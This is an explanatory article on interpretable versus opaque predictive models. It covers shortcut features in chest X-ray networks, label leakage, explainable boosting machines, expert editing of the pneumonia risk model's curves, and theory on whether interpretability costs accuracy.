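# Choosing between interpretable and opaque models when experts must check which features a model uses

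## The choice between interpretable and opaque models

A predictive model predicts an outcome from a description of a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or an X-ray image. In machine learning, a program builds the model by adjusting it until its predictions fit past cases with known outcomes. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use. Features may be supplied as columns in a table, or the model may have to extract them from raw data. With an interpretable model, a person can see directly which features it uses and how. An opaque model, such as a deep neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees, is too complex for a person to follow. The choice matters most when a specialist has to confirm that the features behind a prediction are relevant to the problem, because a model can score well using features that no doctor or engineer would accept.

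In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The network's AUC was 0.931 on X-rays that came from the same two systems but were not used in training, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

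Of the training images, 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled test, so a network could get most of a good score by recognising the hospital. In the published version of the study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps showed that it responded to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

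Retellings tend to merge the two networks into one that diagnosed pneumonia from the token. Nobody traced the pneumonia network's predictions to the token itself, and the token wasn't even necessary, since most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. The better evidence is an experiment in the same study. The team assembled training sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases fell between the hospitals. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. (Indiana had only 39 positive images, so its figures are rough.)

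The held-out test couldn't reveal this because it measures how often predictions match labels on more data of the same kind. If the hospital is correlated with the disease in the training images, it is also correlated with the disease in the held-out images, so a rule based on the hospital scores well on both. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the same problem with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes in both the training and held-out data. The network relied on position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Position was a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the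 available data but has no lasting connection to the thing being predicted. Exposing a shortcut requires data in which the feature no longer predicts the label. The usual way to look for such data is external validation, which means testing on data from places or times that did not supply the training data.

### Three questions about a feature

A specialist who wonders whether a model uses the right features may have any of these in mind:

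1. Does the model rely on the feature?
2. Does the feature predict the outcome in the data?
3. Will that link hold where people use the model?

A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its predictions. That is a fact about the model, and an experiment can settle it. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that draws a chosen disease finding into a healthy chest X-ray. Adding a single finding shifted the predictions of every tested model for all the other findings as well; adding fluid in the lungs, for instance, changed the predicted probability of a hernia. (The inference is only as good as the edit. If the tool alters something else in the picture, the model may be responding to that.)

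A feature can predict the outcome in the data even if the model doesn't use it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). Then they computed Shapley values, a popular way to divide a prediction among features. The method reveals a patient's features one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

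The credit a feature gets depends on what we assume about the features that are still hidden. One version fills them in without regard to the known ones. For a linear model, feature $i$ then gets the credit $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is its weight in the model, $x_i$ the patient's value and $\mu_i$ the average value. BMI has no weight in the model, so it gets zero credit. The other version fills in hidden features with values that usually go with the known ones. BMI then gets credit, because a patient's BMI is a clue to waist size.

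Chen and colleagues call the first version "true to the model" and the other "true to the data," and argue that each has its use. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response doesn't need to know which of several correlated genes one model uses. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes mattered, the version true to the data recovered more of the 40. Someone checking a model's features needs the same kind of explanation as the loan applicant, because one that credits an unused feature will mislead them about what the model uses.

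*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between auditing a model and learning about the world, and shows how far one can lead to the other. A model that minimises squared error approximates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the average outcome $Y$ among cases with features $X$, so a good model carries information about the data. That information is limited to associations in the population that supplied the data.

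On the third question, a feature is right if, according to experts and tests, its link to the outcome holds in the setting where people will use the model. The feature need not cause the outcome. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of wet ground, which helps to predict tomorrow's weather because it is a sign of today's. A forecaster can rely on it until someone moves the model to a town full of lawn sprinklers. Neither the model nor its training data includes information about the sprinklers, so spotting the problem takes someone who knows the town.

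### How a feature goes wrong

Wrong features usually pass the first two questions, because the model uses them and they predict the outcome in the data. They fail the third question in different ways.

Some features are artefacts of data collection. If a botanist photographs healthy leaves on a laboratory bench and diseased leaves in the field, a model can separate the two by the background. Tables have artefacts too. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes data in which one source supplied mostly sick patients and another mostly healthy ones. Someone then numbered the patients source by source, so a low patient number predicts disease.

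Other patterns come from past treatment or decisions. Suppose a factory overhauls its oldest pumps every month. Its records will show old pumps failing less often than new ones, and a model built on those records will rate old pumps as safe. If a manager then skips the overhauls, the old pumps will fail more often. Similarly, a well-known pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively.

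Chest drains show how large the effect can be. A drain is a tube that treats a collapsed lung, so it appears on X-rays of patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain but 0.77 for patients without one, who are the ones in danger. External validation may well not reveal this gap, because hospitals everywhere use drains. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* argues more generally that a model that exploits common medical practice may perform well at new sites and still be of little clinical use.

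It isn't clear that newer models have stopped relying on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap in a model pre-trained on both X-rays and medical text, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. But the drain labels for images without a collapsed lung came from an automatic labeller, and when the team checked five of those images, they found drains in three labelled "no drain". The small gap is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

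Finally, a feature can be a trace of the outcome that is already in the record when the model makes its prediction. Suppose a college wants to predict which students will drop out, and its table has a column for returned library cards. Students return their cards after they have decided to leave, so a model that uses this column will look very accurate but won't warn the college in time. *Label leakage unmasked* defines this problem as predictors that contain information derived from the target or causally downstream of it. Its example is autism screening data in which the features include the questionnaire items that determine the label.

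Sometimes a feature that reveals the outcome won't exist yet when the model has to run. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* concerns models that predict events during a hospital stay from diagnostic codes, which staff finalise only after discharge. One such code, for brain death, is close to a record of the outcome when the task is to predict death in hospital. Testing on old records from another hospital may not expose the problem, because those records contain the same codes. A clerk who knows when staff fill in each field could spot it from a list of the features.

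### What "interpretable" can mean

There is no agreed definition of interpretability. The most useful attempt to sort out the meanings is Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which separates transparency (how does the model work?) from post-hoc explanation (what else can a person learn from it?). Transparency in turn covers several things:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
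- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, and can prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

Decomposability matters most for checking features. A cardiologist can check a model's sixty curves one at a time, even though they are too many to hold in one's head. A two-line formula that uses a column named "component 7" is easy to simulate, but the cardiologist can't check that feature without knowing what the column represents.

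Freiesleben and colleagues give a simple example of a decomposable model. It predicts a Portuguese pupil's mathematics grade as 10.46 plus 0.77 for every point by which the pupil's grade in Portuguese exceeds the average. The 10.46 is the predicted grade of a pupil with an average mark in Portuguese, and the 0.77 is the strength of the association. A small neural network reduced the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, though it used all the available features and the formula used only one. The network's weights cannot be interpreted individually in this way, because a high value for one of them may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the others.

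Readable weights can also be misread. As Lipton points out, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight correctly describes how the model uses vaccination, but anyone who reads it as a finding about vaccines is treating an answer to the first of the three questions as an answer to the third.

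### Tables, and everything else

A column headed "age" has a meaning on its own, but a single pixel does not. An X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, the size Zech's team used, has 50,176 brightness values. A linear model would give each value a visible weight, but a radiologist would learn almost nothing from those weights because disease shows up in patterns across many pixels. Sound has the same problem, with thousands of pressure readings per second. Text is an intermediate case, because words have meanings on their own but can mislead out of context, as "pneumonia" does when taken from "no sign of pneumonia".

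With images, sound and text, a person or a network has to extract features before an expert has anything to check. A person might measure the width of the heart and type it into a table, while a network learns its own features, which come without names. According to Lipton, linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to keep up with deep networks, and those inputs are no longer intuitive, while deep networks work on raw inputs that people can at least look at. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, maintains that simple models often match complex ones on tables with meaningful columns, a claim that remains in dispute, and grants that deep learning has brought major gains on images. The condition about meaningful columns matters because anonymous or heavily processed columns leave an expert about as badly off as pixels do.

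### Four options

An expert who must approve a model's features can be given quite different things to look at.

With an interpretable model on given features, the expert can inspect the model itself. It may be a list of rules, a points table or an additive model, whose prediction is a sum of separate curves, one per feature. A doctor can inspect the curve for age and object to a bump in it. Rudin prints a model that predicts re-arrest using three rules about age, sex and past offences. Readers can see that it doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS, a proprietary score widely used in US courts, doesn't use it either, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

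A network that predicts through named concepts is meant to make an image as readable as a table. A concept is a property named in the expert's own vocabulary, such as "bone spur". The network estimates each concept from the image and then computes its prediction from those estimates. The expert sees a list of estimates (bone spur 0.9, narrowed joint 0.2) with their weights, and can dispute both the estimates and the weights. The list doesn't show how the network arrived at 0.9, so that estimate may still rely on a shortcut. Training has to impose the concepts because networks don't align with them on their own. Freiesleben and colleagues, for example, reproduce the case of a single network unit that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

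The third option is to keep the opaque model and add post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. The expert sees a heat map over the image, a ranking of features, or a surrogate, which is a simple model that imitates the opaque one. These explanations are reliable only if they are faithful, meaning that they closely match what the model computes. In Rudin's example of an unfaithful surrogate, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A surrogate could reproduce its predictions quite accurately with a rule based on race, which would wrongly imply that the model uses race. Heat maps can show which parts of an image a network uses without showing how it uses them. Rudin prints nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph.

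Still, post-hoc methods can reveal some of the features an opaque model uses. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. The method labelled one of the model's top concepts "wiring", and the images that activated it most strongly showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. To measure how reliable such discoveries are, researchers plant a flaw in a model, such as a false hospital tag, and check whether the explanations reveal it.

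The remaining option is an opaque model that people only validate. The expert sees no features, only scores, ideally from several outside sites and for separate groups of patients. One argument for this option draws on Lipton's observation that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. That holds as long as the test resembles the use in every way that matters, which an expert still has to judge. In the collapsed-lung example, the scores revealed the problem only after a radiologist had looked through the cases the network missed, noticed how many had no drain, and labelled the test images by whether a drain was present.

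## Case studies: additive models that experts can read and correct

The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk came from a large research project in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and revisits its data two decades later.

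One of the methods being tested produced plain rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals probably sent many of them straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that lowered their risk.

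The most accurate model in the project was a neural network. On one dataset its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight and adds up the results. The team still judged the network too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. They knew several ways to fix the network's asthma problem, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive care, which could have led the network to rate them as low-risk too. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anyone could change to zero or a positive number.

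The team inferred that the network relied on asthma because a simpler method had found the asthma pattern in the same data. So the case isn't direct evidence that the network would have harmed anyone. It does show how little the team could check, because they had found the one flaw they knew about in a different model.

### How the additive model works

For their return to the data, Caruana and colleagues used an additive model with pairwise terms. It predicts a probability of death $p$ through the formula

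$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The left side is the log-odds of death, a scale on which adding 0.69 doubles the odds. $\beta_0$ is a baseline that every patient shares. Each $f_i$ is a shape function, a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the prediction. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line, which can't show that very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous. Each $f_{ij}$ covers two features at once, and a reader can inspect it as a heat map. The model leaves out most possible pairs.

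The best-known software for such models is the explainable boosting machine, part of Microsoft's InterpretML library. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, set out its training procedure:

1. Start with the same prediction for everyone, the log-odds of the overall rate in the training data. The gaps between predictions and outcomes are the residuals.
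2. Fit a very small decision tree to the residuals, using one feature only. With at most three end points, the tree amounts to a couple of cut-offs, such as "under 50, 50 to 70, over 70", with a number for each range. Shrink those numbers to about a hundredth of their size and add them to the model.
3. Recompute the residuals and do the same with the next feature. After the last feature, start again with the first, for up to 5,000 rounds. Stop early if predictions on separate validation data no longer improve.
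4. Add up all the trees that used age. None of them used anything else, so their sum is a single stepped curve over age. Do the same for every other feature.
5. For each pair of features, fit a quick two-feature tree to the residuals that remain. Keep the pairs that reduce the error most, and train terms for them by the same cycle of small steps.
6. Subtract from each term its average over the training data, and add these averages to the baseline.

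At each step, ordinary boosting picks whichever feature reduces the error most, so a strong feature can absorb the signal of weaker ones that correlate with it. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), describing a model for finding storm-cloud tops in satellite images, explains that using the features in turn gives each one a chance to contribute, and that small steps make the order nearly irrelevant.

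The centring in step 6 makes the height of a curve meaningful. Without it, someone could add 3 to the baseline, subtract 1 from the age curve and subtract 2 from a pair term without changing any prediction. After centring, a value above zero means that the feature raises this patient's risk score compared with its average contribution, and an expert can delete a whole curve without changing the average score.

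Pair terms cause a subtler version of the same problem. Suppose half the patients are old, half have cancer, the two are unrelated, and the model adds one point to the score of old patients with cancer. The model could represent this with flat curves for age and cancer and a pair table that has a 1 in the cell for old patients with cancer and zeros elsewhere. It could also use a constant of 0.25, an age curve that adds 0.25 for old patients and subtracts 0.25 for young ones, a cancer curve that adds 0.25 for patients with cancer and subtracts 0.25 for those without, and a pair table that adds 0.25 for patients who have both or neither and subtracts 0.25 for the rest. Both versions give every patient the same score, but someone who saw only the flat curves would conclude that age doesn't matter.

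Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, remove the ambiguity by moving as much as possible from the pair tables into the single-feature curves. Their algorithm subtracts the average of each row and column from the table, adds it to the matching curve, and repeats this until every row and column averages zero. For a given mix of patients, there is only one such result. In models trained on real data, some effects contradicted those shown before the adjustment. Before reading the curves, an expert therefore needs to know whether the software has made this adjustment.

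Caruana and colleagues made the error bars by training the pneumonia model on 100 random resamples of the patients and drawing bars of one standard deviation around the average curve. They call them "pseudo-errorbars" because this method tends to understate the uncertainty of complex models. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) say that resampling is so slow that it is hard to know which features truly matter. They derive error bars from statistical theory instead, after changing the training so that the model keeps a moving average of its trees instead of the usual sum.

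### What the pneumonia curves exposed

The dataset has 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. The final model has 56 terms: one for each feature and 10 for pairs of features, out of 1,035 possible pairs. On 4,352 test patients, its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.854 without the pair terms, 0.846 for a random forest (a large ensemble of trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

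Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that these margins are small. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model roughly matched it. The gap of 0.09 in the original story comes from the other dataset, which the study didn't revisit. It would take many datasets to tell whether additive models usually match opaque ones.

The asthma pattern was still there, now visible as a drop in the graph for patients with asthma. Two more graphs looked similarly suspicious, showing lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. The rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rule about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had worried about them. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got help sooner, but they had no treatment data to confirm this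 and proposed editing the terms only if further investigation supported it.

The heart-rate curve was high for very slow and very fast hearts and flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When the team looked at the records, they found no patients in that range. For 91% of patients the heart rate was recorded as 0, apparently because staff had entered 0 whenever the rate was normal or they hadn't measured it. The model's prediction for a rate of 75 is therefore an accident of training. A new hospital that recorded actual heart rates would get such predictions for every patient in that range.

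Age had the most detailed curve. Risk was flat until about 50, then rose slowly until 66 and quickly until 90, with small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. The error bars around 67 were narrow, and the team wondered whether retirement had changed people's insurance or their readiness to see a doctor. The bars were wider at 86. Doctors may have treated patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be noise. The drop after 100 is based on very few patients.

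In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana gives the rule of thumb that jumps in the graphs at round numbers nearly always come from human or social causes, such as a policy. He also recommends comparing the graphs with those of models trained on other data, such as data from other years.

Whether low risk for asthmatics counts as an error depends on who uses the model. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under normal care should keep the asthma term, because asthmatics who receive that care die less often. A hospital deciding who gets the care should remove it. In terms of the three questions about a feature, the model relies on asthma and asthma predicts survival in the data for both users, but the link holds only if asthmatics keep getting intensive care.

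### A correction in numbers

Because the terms simply add up, anyone can work out what a correction does to a patient. The baseline for a death rate of about 10% is $-2.197$. At age 86 the age curve adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1.0. If all other terms are zero, the patient's score is

$$-2.197 + 0.35 + 1.0 = -0.847, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.847}} \approx 0.30$$

Suppose the patient has asthma and the asthma term is $-0.3$ (an illustrative value). The score falls to $-1.147$ and the predicted risk to 24%. If a doctor sets the term to zero, the risk returns to 30%. If the doctor sets it to $+0.3$, on the grounds that asthma is dangerous without prompt care, the risk is 37%. With an admission threshold of, say, 25%, the hospital would admit this patient only if it used one of the corrected models.

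The doctor can be confident about the direction of the change but not its size. Estimating how often asthmatics die of pneumonia without aggressive treatment would require records of such patients, and the dataset has few or none. Withholding treatment to collect such records would be unethical, so the value of $+0.3$ would have to come from outside the data.

### Physicians and data scientists as editors

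In the 1990s, correcting a model meant asking a programmer to change a weight. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors make corrections themselves in a web browser. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, level it with its neighbour, replace it with a straight line, set it to zero, or force it to only rise or only fall with as little change as possible. After each edit, the tool recomputes accuracy for all patients and for those the edit affects. It also shows which other features are unusually common among the affected patients, and it keeps a log where the user can note the reason for each change.

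Two physicians on the research team tried correcting real additive models. One model used the records of 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its temperature curve dipped between 103 and 104 °F for no apparent physiological reason. Doctors may have waited to see whether a drug would bring the fever down, and so treated sepsis too late for the model to count the treatment. The physician flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't underestimate how sick these children were.

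The curve for breathing rate rose unevenly above the normal range, with a plateau in the middle. The physician recognised that the plateau reflected children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast but seldom need treatment for sepsis. A data scientist with no medical training could easily have replaced the curve with a straight line, which would have erased the plateau. The physician instead used a tool that only removes falls in the curve.

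In the pneumonia model, the team smoothed the jump in predicted risk at age 86 and raised the risk after age 100 to the level of slightly younger patients. The second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, most of them women. It changed two correct predictions of survival into predictions of death, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. The team also set the asthma term to zero, which they describe as cautious because one could argue for a positive value.

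Accuracy figures like these can help catch a clumsy edit, but they can't confirm that an edit is right. The patients in the tool come from the same records as the training data, so the asthmatics among them also received intensive care. A model that no longer treats asthma as protective should therefore predict their outcomes slightly worse. Wang and colleagues accepted this, called accuracy on existing data a secondary measure, and planned to follow the edited sepsis model in a large hospital. Their study demonstrates that physicians can find and change suspicious curves, but it has no data on whether patients benefit.

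They also watched seven data scientists edit a model of loan repayment. All seven already used additive models at work, so their enthusiasm for the tool is weak evidence of how others would react to it. In this model, people with almost no debt looked slightly less likely to repay than people with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because someone without debts may have no experience with credit. Two of those five raised the curve anyway, one because they thought people shouldn't be penalized for having no debt. Another wanted to ask a finance expert first, and another left the trend alone. One participant worried that the tool would let anyone add whatever relationship they liked. The participants disagreed partly about what a lender ought to reward, which more repayment data wouldn't settle.

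### When a correction costs accuracy

The medical edits barely changed the scores, but Hsiao and colleagues report a case in which corrections lowered them substantially. Their model predicts lateral spreading, in which an earthquake turns wet soil to liquid and the ground slides sideways. It uses five features of 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. According to physics, shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, but the model's curve showed lower risk where the water was less than 0.7 metres down. The training data had only 21 such sites, and the ground had spread at two of them.

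The team kept the stretches of each curve that agreed with physics, fitted a smooth rising or falling line through them, and replaced the rest. For distance to the river, they drew a step by hand. In three pair tables, they also replaced the cells that departed most from the new curves. In the table for groundwater and shaking, this was about 12% of the cells. Test accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80, mostly because false alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of the test sites.

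At one site, 90 metres from the river, the shaking was strong but the ground held. The original model predicted this correctly because its pair term for river distance and shaking contributed $-3.7$. In the edited model that term contributed $+3.2$, and the prediction was wrong. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right for the wrong reason. The ground probably held because of a factor missing from the features, such as soil type, and the terms fitted to the available features had compensated for its absence.

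They may be right that the odd patterns were quirks of Christchurch, but testing on more sites from the same earthquake can't confirm it. If they are right, the edited model should do better than the original on a different earthquake. If shallow groundwater tends to occur with firm soil elsewhere too, the edit removed useful information. The study covers only one earthquake, so the loss of 0.08 in AUC is compatible with both explanations. The team also left the model's most influential term, which combined elevation with shaking, unchanged. The experts couldn't say what elevation stood for, so they had no basis for correcting the term.

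Experts can also impose their knowledge before training. *ParamBoost* (2026) describes an additive model of how people choose between walking, cycling, driving and public transport. Its designers required that longer journeys make an option less attractive, and that each extra minute matter less than the one before. They report more meaningful curves with a modest loss of accuracy. For bus and rail, though, the data didn't support the second requirement, so the designers reversed it to make each extra minute matter more than the one before. They would have kept the wrong shape if they had only checked whether the curves matched their expectations.

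### Thousands of terms

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could go through in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model on 195,901 patients, with 3,956 features each, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It predicted about as well as the best opaque method they tried (AUC 0.7833 against 0.7835), but it has 4,456 terms, each with its own graph, which is more than anyone is likely to read.

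The team sorted the terms separately for each patient, starting with the ones that raise the risk most. A doctor can judge whether the resulting list makes sense. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the list began with the number of hospital stays, 40 in all, 19 of them in the past year. For another patient, also at 93%, it showed six drugs, mostly for cancer and its treatment. Together the six drugs add 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a return to the hospital by more than four.

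This checks one prediction at a time, though, so a bad term that matters only to a rare group of patients will go unnoticed until one of them arrives. A list that starts with the terms that raise the risk also makes errors like the asthma one harder to spot, because a term that wrongly lowers the risk will be at the end.

### Features that share a signal

Correlated features are a problem even in a small model. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained additive models to predict re-arrest from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. One explainable boosting machine was trained on each feature in turn, as is usual, while a greedy version always picked the most useful feature next. Their average losses were almost the same, at 0.586 and 0.589, but the usual version had clear effects for race, while the greedy version's race graph was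 nearly flat.

Both graphs are correct about their own model. But the flat graph doesn't show that the predictions have nothing to do with race, because other features that correlate with race may carry the same information. Chang and colleagues give postcodes as an example. They prefer the version that trains on each feature in turn because it spreads the effect over all the features involved, so people are more likely to notice a bias, but they don't claim that it is closer to the true causes.

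Because features share signals in this way, removing the asthma column and retraining may not fully fix the asthma problem. The pneumonia data also has columns for wheezing and chronic lung disease, and the new model could use them to recover part of the pattern. The effect would then be spread over several graphs, none of them labeled asthma. In his slides, Caruana therefore advises leaving suspect features in, letting the model become as biased as the data can make it, and then editing the finished graphs.

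That works better, but not perfectly. When a doctor sets the asthma term to zero in a finished model, the other curves don't change, so the wheezing curve keeps any share of the asthma effect it picked up during training. Pair terms that involve asthma also stay unless the editor changes them, as Hsiao and colleagues did. Looking at related features together is a partial remedy. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (2025) proposes a way to measure the importance of whole groups, which could show an expert how much the model depends on all lung-related features.

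### Curves too irregular to check

These case studies assume that an expert can tell whether a curve is reasonable by looking at it. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) notes that much of the work on additive models takes this for granted, even when the curves are very complicated. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and heat maps of a standard explainable boosting machine are so irregular that a practitioner can't meaningfully compare them with what is known about the subject.

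In Koike's alternative, the bivariate additive model, every term covers two features and has the form $a\,e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance from a centre point. Plotted over the two features, a term is a single smooth hill, or a valley if $a$ is negative, and its slopes can be steeper on one side than on the other. Training chooses the two features for each term and the position, height and width of the hill. A model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic needs only three terms. One raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, another lowers it for adults in third class, and the last slightly raises it for women travelling without a spouse or siblings.

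On six datasets, Koike compared models of 15 such terms with explainable boosting machines. For hourly bicycle rentals, the new model's average error was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for a standard machine without pair terms and 49.4 for one with pair terms, the kind that Caruana and colleagues used. On Californian house prices, the new model's error was more than a quarter higher than that of the machine with pair terms. On the three classification tasks, the two were within 0.02 AUC of each other, so the simpler terms lost little accuracy there.

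In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) observe that practitioners tend to communicate in thresholds, so in classification tasks their model gives each numerical feature at most one low and one high cut-off. On liver-disease data, it set the high cut-off for bilirubin at 5.94. Of the patients at or above that level, 58% had the most advanced stage of the disease, compared with 35% of all patients. On a heart-disease dataset, the model's AUC was 0.880, compared with 0.895 for an explainable boosting machine without pairwise interactions.

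Neither study asked specialists to find errors in the models. Koike personally compared the Titanic terms with the historical record. Only experiments with people can settle whether doctors spot more mistakes in simple graphs than in jagged ones. There is reason to doubt that they do, because several of the discoveries in the pneumonia data were irregularities, such as the jump at 86, and a smooth, hill-shaped curve cannot represent a jump.

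Chang and colleagues found a case where smoothing hid a problem in the data. In intensive care records, an explainable boosting machine's predicted risk of death dropped sharply at exactly 332 on a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood. Staff usually don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, which was 332. An expert could notice the narrow drop and trace it to the missing values. A smoother type of additive model couldn't fit such a narrow drop, so its curve bent across the whole range from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk for patients whose values in that range were real measurements.

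## Theory: when an interpretable model must lose accuracy

An opaque model can represent patterns that a points table or a handful of curves can't, so it has an advantage wherever such patterns exist. Many people assume that a readable model has to predict less well than an opaque one. When DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI, it included a chart in which the methods that predict best are the hardest to explain. Even Caruana and colleagues, whose additive model roughly matched the opaque ones on pneumonia, wrote of a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility.

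Rudin calls the idea that interpretability must reduce accuracy a myth. She notes that the DARPA chart has no units on its axes and no data behind it, and that a real version would depend on the methods compared. Comparing a decision-tree program from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, for example, would reveal little about interpretability. Her own claim, which benchmarks can test, is that simple methods usually match complex ones on data that has meaningful features and has had some preparation.

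She also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy, because people who understand a model can find mistakes in the data. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. The records included free-text trouble tickets, manhole inspections and accounts of cables from as far back as the 1890s. When the data was held fixed, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions about its origin, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models the team found were small ones with meaningful features. The project is good evidence that interpretable models help people clean up data, but weaker evidence that the final model has to be interpretable, because an opaque model can learn from the cleaned data too.

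Researchers still disagree about whether making a model easier to explain lowers its accuracy. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) describe one side that expects this loss and another that considers it uncommon in practice. Both could be right, since a loss can be possible without being common.

### Interpretability as a constraint

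Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, work out when a loss occurs without defining interpretability. They start with the set $H$ of all models that a learning method may choose from, and suppose that someone has marked a smaller set of them, $H_I$, as interpretable. The method then picks the model with the fewest errors on the training data, either from $H$ or from $H_I$. The marking can follow any rule, such as a limit on the depth of a decision tree, or a panel's verdict that a network's heat maps highlight sensible regions. An expert who refuses to accept certain features restricts the choice of models in the same way.

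The learned model's error rate on new cases has two parts. The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the set. The estimation error is how much higher the learned model's error rate is than that of the best model. It arises because the training sample is finite, and a model can fit patterns that appear in the sample only by chance.

Restricting the choice to $H_I$ can never reduce the approximation error, because every model in $H_I$ is also in $H$. But it can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller set has fewer models that fit chance patterns in the training data. The restriction increases total error only if the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error falls.

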